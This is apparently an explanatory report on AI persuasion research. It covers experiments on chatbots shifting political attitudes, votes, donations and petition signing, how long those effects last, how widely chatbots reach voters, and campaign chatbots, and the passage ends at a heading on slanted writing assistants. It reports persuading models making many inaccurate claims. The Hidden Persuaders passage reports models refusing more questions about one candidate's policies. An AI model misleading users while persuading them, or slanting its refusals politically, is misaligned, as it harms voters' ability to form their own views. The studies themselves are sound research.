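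The two studies disagree about whether conversation is more persuasive than a static message. Argyle and colleagues found no clear advantage for interactive messages, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues found that a conversation was more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model, by 41% for GPT-4o and 52% for GPT-4.5. Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, published in *Science*, were much larger than most earlier work, and their result is probably the better guide for the long, dense conversations they tested.

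Telling a model to use facts and evidence was one of the most effective changes. It raised the average effect to 10.6 points, from 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Prompts based on moral values, or on the sympathetic listening that some canvassers practise, did worse than that basic instruction.

However, when the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to rely on information, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts. Telling one model to invent facts did not make it more persuasive. False claims therefore seem to be a by-product of making so many claims, and a model that made as many claims, all of them true, might be just as persuasive.

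The researchers estimate that combining the best model, prompt and training would move attitudes by 15.9 points, or by 26.5 among people who initially disagreed. The average in their experiments was 9.4 points. Nearly 30% of the claims made under the most persuasive conditions were inaccurate.

The models in the 2026 contest, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, used the same information-heavy approach without any special training for persuasion. They moved attitudes by about 14 points, which is more than the 10.6 points this approach achieved in 2025 and a little less than the estimated maximum. This is consistent with a moderate improvement in a year, but part of the difference may come from the design. The 2026 contest covered only ten issues and measured attitudes with three questions, whereas the 2025 figure comes from hundreds of issues, each with its own set of statements. None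 of these experiments tested GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out after they had ended.

Making more claims may also bring diminishing returns. In the 2025 experiments, where an average conversation contained fewer than six claims, each extra claim was associated with an increase of 0.3 points. In the 2026 contest, the unrestricted AI made 25 more claims than the restricted one and gained 4.2 points, or less than 0.2 per claim. It was already sending people nearly 1,800 words in a quarter of an hour, over six turns of 294 words. A future model could write ten times as much, but few people would read it. Further gains would have to come from choosing better claims, and these experiments provide little evidence of how large those gains could be.

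### Candidates in real elections

Views on a presidential candidate seem harder to move than views on a policy. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), chatbots argued for one of the two leading candidates before the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) reports that among more than 2,300 Americans, the chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. This was about four times the effect of political advertisements, but less than a third of the effect on UK policy views. One possible reason is that most Americans had probably heard the main arguments about Donald Trump many times by then, while few Britons will have heard the main arguments about a typical policy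 statement.

Lin and colleagues also asked how people would vote if the election were held that day. Americans were 3.1 percentage points more likely to choose Harris after talking to the chatbot that supported her than after talking to the one that supported Trump. The equivalent figures were 8.4 points for Mark Carney in Canada and 9.5 for Rafał Trzaskowski in Poland. (These points are shares of people.)

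Such figures overstate the effect of one chatbot because they combine it with the rival chatbot's effect in the opposite direction. Comparing the same people's answers before and after the conversation gives a rise of 2.1 points for Harris and 5.0 for Carney.

Lin and colleagues also tested more directly whether facts matter by telling some chatbots to avoid facts and evidence. In Canada, the ordinary chatbot raised the share of people who would vote for Pierre Poilievre by 7.2 points, while the one told to avoid facts raised it by only 2.5. The two chatbots' effects did not differ significantly for Carney or for either Polish candidate. Facts probably help a chatbot persuade, but it can shift some stated votes without them.

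Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), so the results may not apply to a real campaign. The warning could have made people more resistant, in which case a chatbot that hid its purpose would be more persuasive. But a voter who suspects manipulation can end the chat, which few paid participants do.

Many of these papers also share authors. Hause Lin and David Rand worked on both the *Science* and the *Nature* papers, and Kobi Hackenburg was a lead author of most of the others. Agreement among the papers is therefore weaker confirmation than agreement among separate groups would be.

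### From opinions to actions

People can agree with an argument without acting on it. Hackenburg and colleagues addressed this problem with an experiment in which participants could donate some of their £1 bonus to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. The AI, Claude Opus 4.6, had instructions to explain in concrete terms what a donation would achieve.

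Compared with people who had a non-political chat, those who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more and those who talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more. But participants were only giving away part of a pound they had just received, which is weak evidence of whether they would set up a monthly payment or change their vote.

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 UK adults, in which AI models tried to persuade people to sign real petitions on subjects such as electoral reform, facial recognition and pig welfare. Signing was free but meant giving up some privacy, because people had to enter their name and email address on a separate page and agree to receive updates from the organisation behind the petition. The conversation raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage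 points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. Average support for the petitions rose by only 0.15 standard deviations in the second experiment, which would be about 4 points in the hypothetical town of 100 people.

The versions of the AI that changed attitudes most were not the ones that led to the most signatures. The correlation between effects on support and effects on signing was 0.05 across the 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first experiment, and 0.18 across the eight strategies in the second. Neither correlation is clearly different from zero.

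The lack of a clear correlation is only weak evidence that the two effects are unrelated. With only eight strategies, a measured correlation of 0.18 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. The strategies also had fairly similar effects on signing, between 16.2 and 23.7 points, which makes any relationship harder to detect.

More convincingly, telling the model to provide information about the issue raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations in the first experiment, compared with 0.07 for other prompts, but was no better at getting signatures. In the second experiment, it was again among the best of the eight strategies for changing attitudes, but the worst for getting people to sign. The most effective strategy for getting signatures let the model choose freely from all the techniques, including emotional appeals and asking people to plan when and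 how they would act.

Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the people whose attitudes changed were mostly not the people who were moved to sign. Attitudes changed mostly among those who did not already support the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from those who did. Someone who already dislikes facial recognition can't become much more opposed to it, but may still need persuading to sign a petition. Lin and colleagues found a similar pattern in the United States. Their chatbots changed candidate preference mainly among voters who favored the opposing candidate, and raised the stated likelihood of voting mainly among those who already supported the candidate being promoted.

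A sudden rise in petitions, donations or letters to politicians after an AI release could come entirely from people who already held the same views, so it would not show that attitudes had changed. Attitudes could also shift with no visible increase in activity. Politicians respond to organised pressure as well as to polls, so an AI that mobilises existing supporters could change a law before it changes many people's attitudes.

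## How long the change lasts and whether repetition adds to it

Most of the AI's effect in the 2026 persuasion contest was temporary. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues invited all their participants back. About two-thirds of those from the three attitude experiments (2,782 people) rated the same policy statements again, a median of 10 months after their conversations. In this group, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4.

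The 95% confidence interval for the AI's remaining effect runs from 0.4 to 3.3 points. That is about 3% to 26% of its initial effect, with a best estimate of 14%. For the human persuaders, the best estimate is 5%, and the interval includes zero. AI persuasion may last better than human persuasion, but these data can't establish that, because they are also consistent with the humans retaining 26% of their effect.

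Hackenburg and colleagues preregistered the original experiments but not the follow-up. They reused the original statistical models and changed only the outcome, which left them less room to pick a flattering analysis. Even so, a lower bound of 0.4 points is close enough to zero that a modest change in method might make the effect undetectable. Dropout is a smaller worry, because return rates were similar after AI and human conversations and the AI's lead remained after correcting for people who didn't come back.

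The 1.9-point figure is also an average over different delays. Participants in the canvasser experiment had waited only about five months, so the effect at ten months may be a little lower.

The effect on donations became undetectable sooner. About four and a half months after the fundraising experiment, participants received a new £1 bonus and again chose how much to give to Save the Children. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on this second decision, although the AI had raised the first donation by 21.3 pence. The charity still has the first donations, however. Persuasion that leads to an action only has to last until the person acts, so a temporary shift in the week before a referendum could have permanent consequences.

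A lasting effect of 1.9 points is small compared with 12.9, but if it is real, it is large for a 14-minute chat. Edelmann and colleagues' estimate implies that an average adult changes by about that much in a decade. The comparison is loose, because their estimate covers changes in both directions, while a persuader pushes everyone the same way.

### After one and two months

Earlier experiments had shorter follow-ups. For the 2025 *Science* paper, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants one month after they had talked to GPT-4o, and found that 36% of the effect remained for the first conversation and 42% for the second. In an AFP article carried by Vanguard, co-author David Rand gave a slightly higher figure for Britain, around half, and said that one-third of the effect remained in the United States. Lin and colleagues' chatbot moved likely Trump voters by 3.9 points, and a third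 of that would be 1.3 points.

By contrast, *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) found a change that lasted at least two months. Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it, and GPT-4 Turbo argued against that evidence for about eight minutes. In the first of two studies, belief fell by 16.8 points more than in a control group, on a scale from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). Ten days and two months later, belief had not changed significantly from its level right after the conversation. Even if the 14% of participants who skipped the follow-up had all returned to their original beliefs, the effect would have been 12.7 points, about three-quarters of its initial size.

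These figures need some caution because *Science* later published an expression of concern about the paper. Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the researchers had applied their screening criteria inconsistently and that a coding error had added extraneous rows to the public dataset. Costello and colleagues released corrected data in September 2026, with 748 people in the first study and 1,346 in the second, and still report that the effect lasted two months. Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* quotes the political scientist Brendan Nyhan as saying that he and his students reproduced the results in two independent experiments. He doesn't specify whether those experiments included a two-month follow-up.

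| What the persuader tried to change | Time since conversation | Share of the effect left |
|---|---|---|
| Views on UK policies (GPT-4o, 2025) | 1 month | 36–42% |
| Preference between US candidates (AI) | 1 month | about one-third |
| Belief in a conspiracy theory (GPT-4 Turbo) | 2 months | no detectable loss |
| Donations (AI and canvassers) | 4.5 months | none detectable |
| Views on UK policies (AI, 2026) | median 10 months | 14% |
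| Views on UK policies (human persuaders) | median 10 months | 5%, possibly none |

If the conspiracy result is right, the change may have lasted for several reasons. A conspiracy theory is a belief about what happened rather than an evaluation, as an attitude is, so someone who learns that their main evidence is wrong may have no way back to it. Someone who has heard twenty good arguments for a policy, by contrast, will go on hearing arguments against it. The AI also addressed the reasons each participant had given instead of making a general case. The difference may also be that Costello and colleagues' participants brought their own theories, while many people in the policy experiments may never have thought about the statement before and may have stopped thinking about it the next day.

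The policy experiments are the better guide for forecasting changes in attitudes. But an AI that changed people's factual beliefs might have more durable effects than those experiments suggest.

### The shape of the decline

Forecasters need retention at times that nobody has measured, so they have to assume a curve. The usual choice is exponential decay, in which an effect loses the same fraction of its remaining size in every equal period:

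effect after t months = initial effect × 2^(−t/h)

Here h is the half-life, the time the effect takes to halve. With 14% of the effect remaining at 10 months, the equation gives a half-life of about 3.5 months. Given the uncertainty in the follow-up, the half-life could be anywhere from two to five months.

A half-life of 3.5 months implies that 82% of the effect should remain after one month, but only about a third to a half remained in the one-month follow-ups. The one-month figures don't predict the later result either. If a 12.9-point effect kept 39% of its size each month, roughly the average of the two *Science* figures, it would be less than a hundredth of a point after ten months, but the 2026 follow-up found 1.9 points. With Rand's figure of one-half, the effect would still shrink to about a hundredth of a point.

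The studies used different models and issues, which could explain some of the mismatch. But a single exponential curve would fit only if retention at one month had been about twice as high in the 2026 contest as in the 2025 experiments, and it isn't obvious why it would have been.

A more natural reading is that the initial effect has a part that fades quickly and a part that lasts:

retention = 0.14 + 0.86 × 2^(−t/h)

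If we choose a half-life of about 17 days for the temporary part, 39% of the initial change remains after one month and 14% after ten. Kiley and Vaisey found a similar pattern in panel surveys, where most movement was temporary. Some of the temporary part may not have been attitude change, because some participants may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that this is unlikely to explain an effect that lasts for months, but it could explain some of what faded.

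Any formula with two adjustable numbers can fit two points, so the fit is not evidence that a permanent part exists. A curve that keeps declining toward zero, ever more slowly, such as retention = (1 + t)^(−1.36), also gives 39% after one month. It gives 4% after ten months, or 0.5 points, which is just inside the confidence interval. After two years, the curve with a permanent part still has 1.8 points left, while the other has less than 0.2. Estimates of social change over several years would therefore depend heavily on which curve is used, and only another follow-up of the same people could show which curve fits better.

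All these figures also come from experiments in which a few thousand people talked to an AI and then went back to friends, newspapers and politicians that the experiment hadn't affected. Those surroundings probably helped to return people's attitudes towards where they started. If a large part of a population had similar conversations at the same time, this effect might be weaker and more of the change might last.

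### Twelve conversations in a year

People who use AI systems talk to them repeatedly, so the total change in their attitudes depends on how the effects of those conversations combine. Suppose someone talks about the same policy once a month with an AI that always argues for the same side, and each conversation alone would shift their attitude by 12.9 points.

The simplest assumption is that effects add up and decay exponentially. With a half-life of 3.5 months, 10.6 of the first 12.9 points remain when the second conversation takes place, which brings the total to 23.5. The third brings it to about 32. Growth stops when the amount lost each month equals the amount gained:

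final shift = effect of one conversation ÷ (1 − share kept each month)

That is 12.9 ÷ (1 − 0.82), or about 72 points immediately after each conversation. This can't be right as a population average. The average rating in the hypothetical town is 50, so it can rise by at most 50 points before everyone gives the maximum answer.

With the one-month retention of 39%, the same formula gives a much smaller shift, which settles at about 21 points after each conversation and drops to 8 before the next. If the conversations stopped, less than a tenth of a point would remain six months later. The formula therefore gives either an impossible shift or a moderate, short-lived one, depending on which follow-up the retention figure comes from.

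Alternatively, only the lasting part of the change may accumulate. If every conversation leaves a permanent 1.9 points, a year of them leaves about 23, which would be several times faster than national opinion has moved on almost any issue. Because the 1.9-point estimate is uncertain, the total could range from about 5 to 40 points.

Repetition might also add nothing. The second conversation would mostly repeat arguments from the first, and anyone those arguments could permanently persuade would already have been persuaded. The lasting shift would then stay at 1.9 points, however many conversations followed.

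| How the effects combine | Calculation | Shift |
|---|---|---|
| They add, with a half-life of 3.5 months | 12.9 ÷ (1 − 0.82) | settles at about 72 points |
| They add, with 39% left after each month | 12.9 ÷ (1 − 0.39) | settles at about 21 points |
| Only the lasting part adds | 12 × 1.9 | about 23 points after a year |
| Each lasting part is half the size of the one before | 1.9 ÷ (1 − 0.5) | never above 3.8 points |
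| Repetition adds nothing | 1.9 | 1.9 points |

(The top two rows show the shift immediately after a conversation. The others leave out the temporary part.)

The true figure is probably somewhere in the range covered by the last three rows, but that range is twelvefold, and there are respectable arguments for both ends. One argument for accumulation is the illusory truth effect, in which repeated claims come to seem more accurate, even to people who know enough to reject them (research cited in Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025, *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*). An AI could also bring new arguments each month. On the other side, the panel surveys suggest that adults usually return to their settled views despite years of repeated messages from all sides, although few of those messages came in long conversations.

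Repeated conversations could matter even if their effects don't add up. Suppose each one restores the shift to 12.9 points, and it then falls to about 5 before the next. While the conversations continue, the person's attitude stays between about 5 and 13 points from where it would otherwise be. The change would last only as long as the person kept using the system, and might be easy to reverse. But researchers couldn't use a survey to distinguish it from a lasting change until the person stopped or the developer replaced the system with one that argued differently.

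### Studies of repeated conversations

No long experiment has shown which of these cases is most accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues identify this as a question for future research. A few recent studies have brought people back for more than one conversation, but none was designed to measure how persuasive effects on attitudes accumulate.

The largest of these studies is *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026). In spring 2025, 770 Italian adults each had four weekly conversations with one of four AI models about climate change, maths anxiety or health misinformation, keeping the same model and topic throughout. After each conversation they rated, among other things, how convinced they still were of their initial arguments and how much the conversation had changed their opinion.

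This is nearly the right design, but several features prevent it from answering the question. The study had no control group without conversations, so any drift over the four weeks could have other causes. The models were instructed to point out fallacies in the participant's arguments, not to argue for a fixed position, so they could have moved different people in different directions. A person's own estimate of how much a conversation changed their mind is also a poor substitute for asking their view before and after. Carrillo and colleagues present the study as a dataset for others to analyse and do not estimate a trend in opinions across the four weeks.

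Rani and colleagues ran a month-long study in which 67 people judged whether news items were real or fake, discussed them with an AI, and then judged new items alone. Accuracy rose by 21% while they had the AI's help. By the fourth week, their accuracy on new items immediately after the AI sessions was 15.3% lower than at the start. But their unaided accuracy before each session did not change significantly, so they may have been tired or relying on the AI during the session rather than losing a skill. The study also measured an ability rather than an attitude. Still, it gives reason not to assume that the benefit or harm from one conversation grows in proportion to the number of conversations.

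The closest thing to a positive result is in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), which included four weeks of follow-up surveys. The paper concludes that emotional support from an AI shifts people's preferences even when they did not choose to receive it. How people feel about a kind of help they have just experienced may be easier to change than their political or moral views.

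Other studies measure attitudes towards political opponents. In *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026), participants argued about politics with GPT-5.1 in separate sessions, some for a side they disagreed with, and the effects depended on how the dialogue was designed. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026) included a longitudinal study of a single five-minute chat with a bot playing a typical Republican. Because it tested only one chat, that study can show how long the effect lasts but not what a second chat would add.

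A decisive experiment would randomly assign people to zero, one or twelve monthly conversations about the same issue and measure their attitudes several months after the last one. If ratings vary as much as they do in the hypothetical town, 100 people in each group would be enough to tell a 23-point shift from a 1.9-point one, but distinguishing 3.8 points from 1.9 would take thousands.

Keeping those people would be harder than recruiting them. Of the 2,644 who registered for the Italian study, only 814 completed all four weekly conversations, and many more would probably drop out over a year. If people who dislike being argued with leave the twelve-conversation group, those who remain will be unusually easy to persuade, and the comparison will overstate how much repetition adds. The experiment would also take well over a year, and the developer would probably have replaced the tested model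 by then.

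## How many people are reached, and how soon

Participants in the experiments in the previous sections were paid to talk to a persuader. Outside a study, the effect on a population depends on how many people have such a conversation.

Far more people use chatbots than encounter one that argues for a side, and the persuasion experiments measured only the second situation. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes Adam Johnson, a graphic designer in West Virginia who already used ChatGPT for meal planning and job hunting. One September evening, he spent hours going through his midterm ballot with it. ChatGPT compared the candidates using criteria he chose and told him it shouldn't tell him how to vote. Johnson used a capable system on a contested subject, but it did not argue for a side.

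### From launch to a billion users

OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022 and has since announced its number of weekly users from time to time. Mediasat reported the last figure below, but all the figures rest on OpenAI's own counts.

| Date | Weekly ChatGPT users |
|---|---|
| November 2023 | 100 million |
| August 2024 | 200 million |
| December 2024 | 300 million |
| February 2025 | 400 million |
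| August 2025 | 700 million |
| October 2025 | 800 million |
| February 2026 | 900 million |
| Late 2026 | more than 1.2 billion |

About one person in seven worldwide now uses ChatGPT in a given week. It gained weekly users slowly at first, then added about 50 million a month between February and October 2025, and has averaged roughly 30 million more a month since.

New products often follow an S-shaped curve, in which adoption starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off. The standard description is a model that the marketing scholar Frank Bass published in 1969. It assumes that some people adopt a product on their own initiative or because of advertising, and others because people around them already have it:

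new adopters = (p + q × share who have adopted) × share who have not

Here p is the coefficient of innovation, the chance that someone adopts in a given year without influence from other users. The coefficient of imitation, q, measures how much that chance rises as more people adopt. The table below uses p = 0.03 and q = 0.4, which are fairly typical for consumer goods.

| Year | Share at the start | Adopt during the year | Share at the end |
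|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 2 | 3.0% | 4.1% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 7.1% | 5.4% | 12.5% |
| 5 | 19.5% | 8.7% | 28.2% |
| 8 | 49.7% | 11.5% | 61.2% |
| 10 | 71.9% | 8.9% | 80.8% |
| 12 | 87.6% | 4.7% | 92.3% |

In the second year, for example, each remaining person has a 3% chance of adopting independently, plus 0.4 × 3% = 1.2% through imitation. Multiplying that 4.2% by the 97% who have not yet adopted shows that 4.1% of the total group adopts that year. Imitation soon becomes the main cause of growth, until few people are left without the product.

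Chatbot use in the United States seems to be in the steep middle of such a curve. *Americans are increasingly using AI bots* (Guskin and Schreier, 2026) reports that 49% of adults have used a chatbot, up from 33% in 2024. That is a rise of around 10 points a year, about the same as in years six to eight of the example.

The Bass model is less useful for predicting where growth will stop. In the model, adoption is fastest when roughly half of the eventual users have joined, so if ChatGPT's growth peaked in 2025, when it had 400 to 800 million weekly users, it would eventually reach 0.8 to 1.6 billion. ChatGPT has already passed the lower end of that range, and a new feature could start another period of rapid growth. The model also counts first-time adopters, whereas weekly users can leave.

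A more important limitation is that the curve describes a new product, while the next highly capable model will probably be added to an existing one. If p were 0.3 instead of 0.03, because most people only had to accept an update, adoption would reach 81% in three years instead of ten. Even three years may be an overestimate for a company that can replace the model behind a billion accounts overnight, in which case the main delay would be its release schedule. OpenAI gave its dots agents to paying subscribers first, and ChatGPT has just over 100 million of those, or about one in twelve of its weekly users.

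### How reach narrows on political subjects

Most chatbot use has nothing to do with politics. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), a survey of 5,119 US adults in February 2026, found that roughly one in four used chatbots daily and 13% used them to get news. Few of the people who get news from chatbots seem to rely on them for it, since only 2% of adults in an August 2025 Pew survey said they often got news this way and 75% said they never did.

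Shortly before the midterm elections, even fewer people were using chatbots to learn about the elections. Pew Research Center's *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (2026) reports that 8% of 5,273 adults surveyed from 12 to 18 October said they were doing so. The share was 11% among adults under 50 and 4% among older ones. Most of these users wanted to know where candidates stood (76%) or whether something they had heard was accurate (71%). Only 40% wanted suggestions for how to vote, which is about 3% of all adults.

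| US adults who ... | Share |
|---|---|
| have used a chatbot | 49% |
| use one daily | about 25% |
| use one to get news | 13% |
| used one for information about the 2026 elections | 8% |
| used one for suggestions on how to vote | about 3% |

Other polls give very different answers. A poll by Anchor Change, a political consultancy, and the Rainey Center found that 9% of voters had ever used AI to learn about politics or make a decision as a voter. Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026) reports that 15% of registered voters planned to seek political information from chatbots. NPR cites a survey for the American Association of Political Consultants Foundation in which about one in five voters consulted chatbots on elections. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), a blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, cites the highest estimate,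 40% of adults, from a survey for the National Conference on Citizenship and the Carter Center.

Much of this variation probably comes from how the questions were worded. Someone who once asked a chatbot what a senator does might answer yes to a broad question about politics and no to a question about using chatbots for this year's elections. Pew's figure is the best for forecasting because its sample is large and its question is specific, but it could miss people who consulted a chatbot only in the last two weeks before voting.

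Records of conversations avoid the problem of wording, although they cover only one company's users. Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* used data for April and May 2026 from Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. About half a percent of US conversations were about politics, roughly the same share as home furnishing, and only 3% of those political conversations ended in advice or a recommendation. Facebook executives used to say that about 6% of what their users saw was political.

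If half a percent of conversations are about politics, someone who talks to Claude five times a week would discuss politics about once every nine months. The previous section's hypothetical person, who has twelve conversations a year about one policy, would be extremely unusual, because an average user would need about 2,400 conversations a year to have twelve about politics of any kind.

Elections increase the political share of conversations, but it remains small. Free Systems compared eight states that held primaries in May with 22 that voted later, and estimated that a primary increased the share by about 20%. Only two of the 210 topics it examined rose more in the states with primaries, so the increase is unlikely to be a coincidence.

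### People who ask for a recommendation

A Yale University study examined what happens when people who use chatbots at least once a week discuss an election with one. The newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat reports that about 2,500 people from 35 states with Senate races talked to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini in October 2026, and that 36% asked for help choosing a candidate.

The Yale study's 36% can't be applied to voters in general. Between a quarter and a half of adults probably use chatbots weekly, so if 36% of them had asked for help choosing a candidate, that would be 9% to 18% of all adults, whereas Pew's survey implies about 3%. People who join a study about chatbots and elections are presumably more likely to ask for such help than people at home. The study therefore shows how chatbots respond when users ask, but not how many people ask.

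The chatbots' responses depended heavily on whether users had shared their views. When users asked for a choice without describing their views, only Grok named a candidate with any regularity, in 14% of conversations. Once users had shared their views, ChatGPT recommended a candidate in 79% of conversations and Claude in 40%, and the other two fell in between. A recommendation based on a user's own priorities is not necessarily an attempt to change them, and the study did not establish whether the recommendations affected anyone's vote.

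In the same campaign, Princeton researchers had 160 users in five states send ChatGPT a fixed set of questions through their own accounts. CITP Blog reports that only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice contained an outright recommendation. The Yale participants could explain themselves over several turns, while the Princeton questions typically named a single priority, such as the cost of living, and a test based on single questions can miss most of what happens in a longer conversation. The two teams may also have counted recommendations differently.

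ChatGPT's behaviour also changed within two weeks. When the researchers repeated the test after the election, asking whom users should have voted for, ChatGPT named a better match in 34 of 616 answers, according to CITP Blog's *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have* (2026). Before the election, 78% of its answers to requests for voting advice had cited Democracy Works, an official source of voting information that OpenAI had built into the product, but none did afterwards. The past tense of the new questions may explain part of the change, but OpenAI's election arrangements may also have been holding recommendations back. If so, a company could greatly increase the number of users who receive recommendations without gaining any new users.

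### Campaigns that start the conversation

CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes chatbots that some campaigns used in 2026 to start conversations with voters. A campaign supplies its speeches, press releases and website text, and the software texts voters an invitation to reply. If someone does, a language model continues the conversation using the campaign's material. One vendor, Convos.ai, then scores each voter from 0 to 100 on how strongly they support the candidate, so the campaign knows whom to contact again.

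Vector Political, a Democratic firm that trains such chatbots, told CBS News that it had sent over 3 million texts, leading to over 35,000 conversations. That is about 1.2 conversations per 100 texts. The firm sells this service, and nobody has independently checked its numbers. It counted texts rather than people, so the share of voters who replied could be higher if many of them received several texts.

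The campaign of Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, gave a similar figure. It sent 23,000 texts, and about 400 people, or 1.7%, had a conversation with the chatbot. Even if each conversation had the full 13.9-point effect from the 2026 persuasion contest, the average attitude among the district's roughly 700,000 adults would have moved by less than 0.01 points. Reaching a tenth of those adults at the same response rate would have taken about 4 million texts, or nearly six per adult, and people would probably have become less willing to reply.

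The people who do reply may matter more to a campaign than their number suggests. Marty Santalucia, a partner at Vector, said that 10% to 20% of them keep texting for at least an hour, much longer than the 14 minutes typical of the experiments. But people who spend an hour texting a campaign are probably unusually interested in politics, and may already have firm views or support the candidate. Without a randomly chosen control group, a campaign can't tell whether the conversation changed anything.

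Campaigns can also try to influence the chatbots that voters already use. Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* describes a Denver-area transit board race that chatbots did not recognise as real. One candidate got profiles for himself and his opponents on Ballotpedia, an election information website, so that it would list the race. Consultants also advise candidates to appear on Wikipedia and Reddit, because chatbots draw on them. This approach reaches anyone who asks a chatbot about the race, without the campaign texting them, but the candidate has far less control over what the chatbot tells them.

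### Why exposure may matter more than persuasiveness

Hackenburg and colleagues point out that digital messages differ much more in how many people see them than in how strongly they affect each person. They cite *For digital mass persuasion, exposure matters more than persuasiveness*, a 2025 preprint by Ben Tappin, one of their co-authors. The argument is based on the calculation from the first section, which multiplies the number of people reached by the effect on each.

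In the 2026 contest, the AI moved people by about 14 points, roughly three times the 4.7 points for ordinary members of the public. Reach can differ by a factor of millions, from Parsi's 400 conversations to a chatbot's billion-plus weekly users. A system that moved people by 14 points but reached only 1% of them would shift the average by 0.14 points. Doubling its persuasiveness would raise that to 0.28, while reaching 30% of people would raise it to 4.2. A system that moved people by only 2 points would still shift the average by 0.6 if it reached 30%.

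This argument is strong for the systems that exist now but weaker as a prediction about superpersuasion, because the small differences between past persuaders don't limit how persuasive a future one could be. A more persuasive system might also reach more people, because it might be better at getting them to answer its first message, stay longer and come back.

For now, several barriers keep reach low, and the most important is probably getting people's attention. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that a 14-minute text conversation is hard to reproduce outside a paid survey, and response rates to campaign texts support this. Many people also dislike the idea of political help from AI. Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), a poll of 1,000 adults, found that 63% were not comfortable using a chatbot to help decide which candidate to vote for.

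Identity checks are a second barrier, because a persuader needs an account or a phone number before it can contact anyone. Hackenburg and colleagues expect digital platforms to tighten these checks as AI improves. Tighter checks would hinder covert networks of fake accounts more than they would hinder a registered campaign or the company that owns the platform.

Disclosure rules probably have less effect. Most US states do not require campaigns to tell voters that they are texting with AI, and Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive.

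Developers also restrict political persuasion. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) bans political advertising on its platform and the use of its products for "scaled campaign messaging" for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure, although campaigns may use them for translation, planning and everyday writing. An effort to change attitudes to unmarried tenants would not obviously break these rules unless the issue was on a ballot. A campaign can also use an openly available model, which its developer can't switch off. The experiments with Llama-3.1-8B suggest that such a model need not be much less persuasive, since training made it as persuasive as an earlier version of GPT-4o.

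Asharq Al-Awsat reports that Anthropic examined 250,000 Claude conversations from October 2026 and found election requests that broke its rules in about 0.002% of them, or around five conversations. That low count doesn't guarantee that few people were reached, because one operator with an automated system could reach many voters from a handful of accounts.

### Assistants that people don't have to seek out

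Low response rates would matter much less if people encountered persuasive AI in products they already used. Pew Research Center's *What is your civic personality?* notes that major social media platforms and search engines now have AI built in. According to CITP Blog, 65% of Americans encounter AI-generated summaries in search results at least sometimes, about eight times the share who told Pew they used chatbots for election information. Someone who searches for a candidate's name may read such a summary without choosing to consult an AI.

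Personal agents could reach people more easily. An assistant that chooses someone's morning news, drafts their replies and answers their questions could raise a subject every day, without needing them to respond to a text from a stranger. It would already have some of their limited attention.

A search summary may have less effect than the conversations in the experiments because it is much shorter. In the 2025 *Science* experiments, a 200-word message still had about two-thirds of the effect of a conversation, but participants were paid to read it. A person looking for a polling station may skip the summary.

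Built-in assistants would also give reach to the companies that run them. Parsi's campaign had to persuade each voter to answer, but such a company can change the responses all its users receive. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that developers could gain influence by deciding which positions their models will generate arguments for. OpenAI's current advertising rules prevent campaigns from buying that reach, but the company could change those rules much faster than a population adopts a new product.

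## How everyday use shifts views without a campaign

An assistant with a billion users can shift attitudes even if nobody uses it to campaign. Language models usually come to favour some positions over others as they learn from large amounts of text and then from people's ratings of their answers. These leanings affect which arguments a model includes, how it words them and which sentence it suggests next. Users then adopt some of what they read, often without noticing.

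Potter, Lai and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden Persuaders*, measured such leanings before the 2024 US presidential election. They asked 18 models to choose between Joe Biden and Donald Trump, 100 times each, and 16 of the models chose Biden every time. A forced choice may reveal little about how models answer ordinary questions, so the researchers also asked about the candidates' policies on 45 topics. The models refused 36% of questions about the negative effects of Biden's policies, but only 17% of those about Trump's. When they did answer these questions, their responses averaged 144 words for Biden and 165 for Trump. Even if every answer were accurate, a reader would come away with more reasons to dislike Trump.

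Post-training seems to strengthen the leaning. For three models, Potter and colleagues could also test the raw version from before post-training. The raw version of Mixtral, a French model, chose Biden in 47 of 100 attempts, while the finished version chose him in all 100. It isn't clear from the study which part of post-training was responsible. The people who rate answers may share certain views, or developers may teach models to avoid kinds of statements that are more common on one political side.

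### Writing with a slanted assistant

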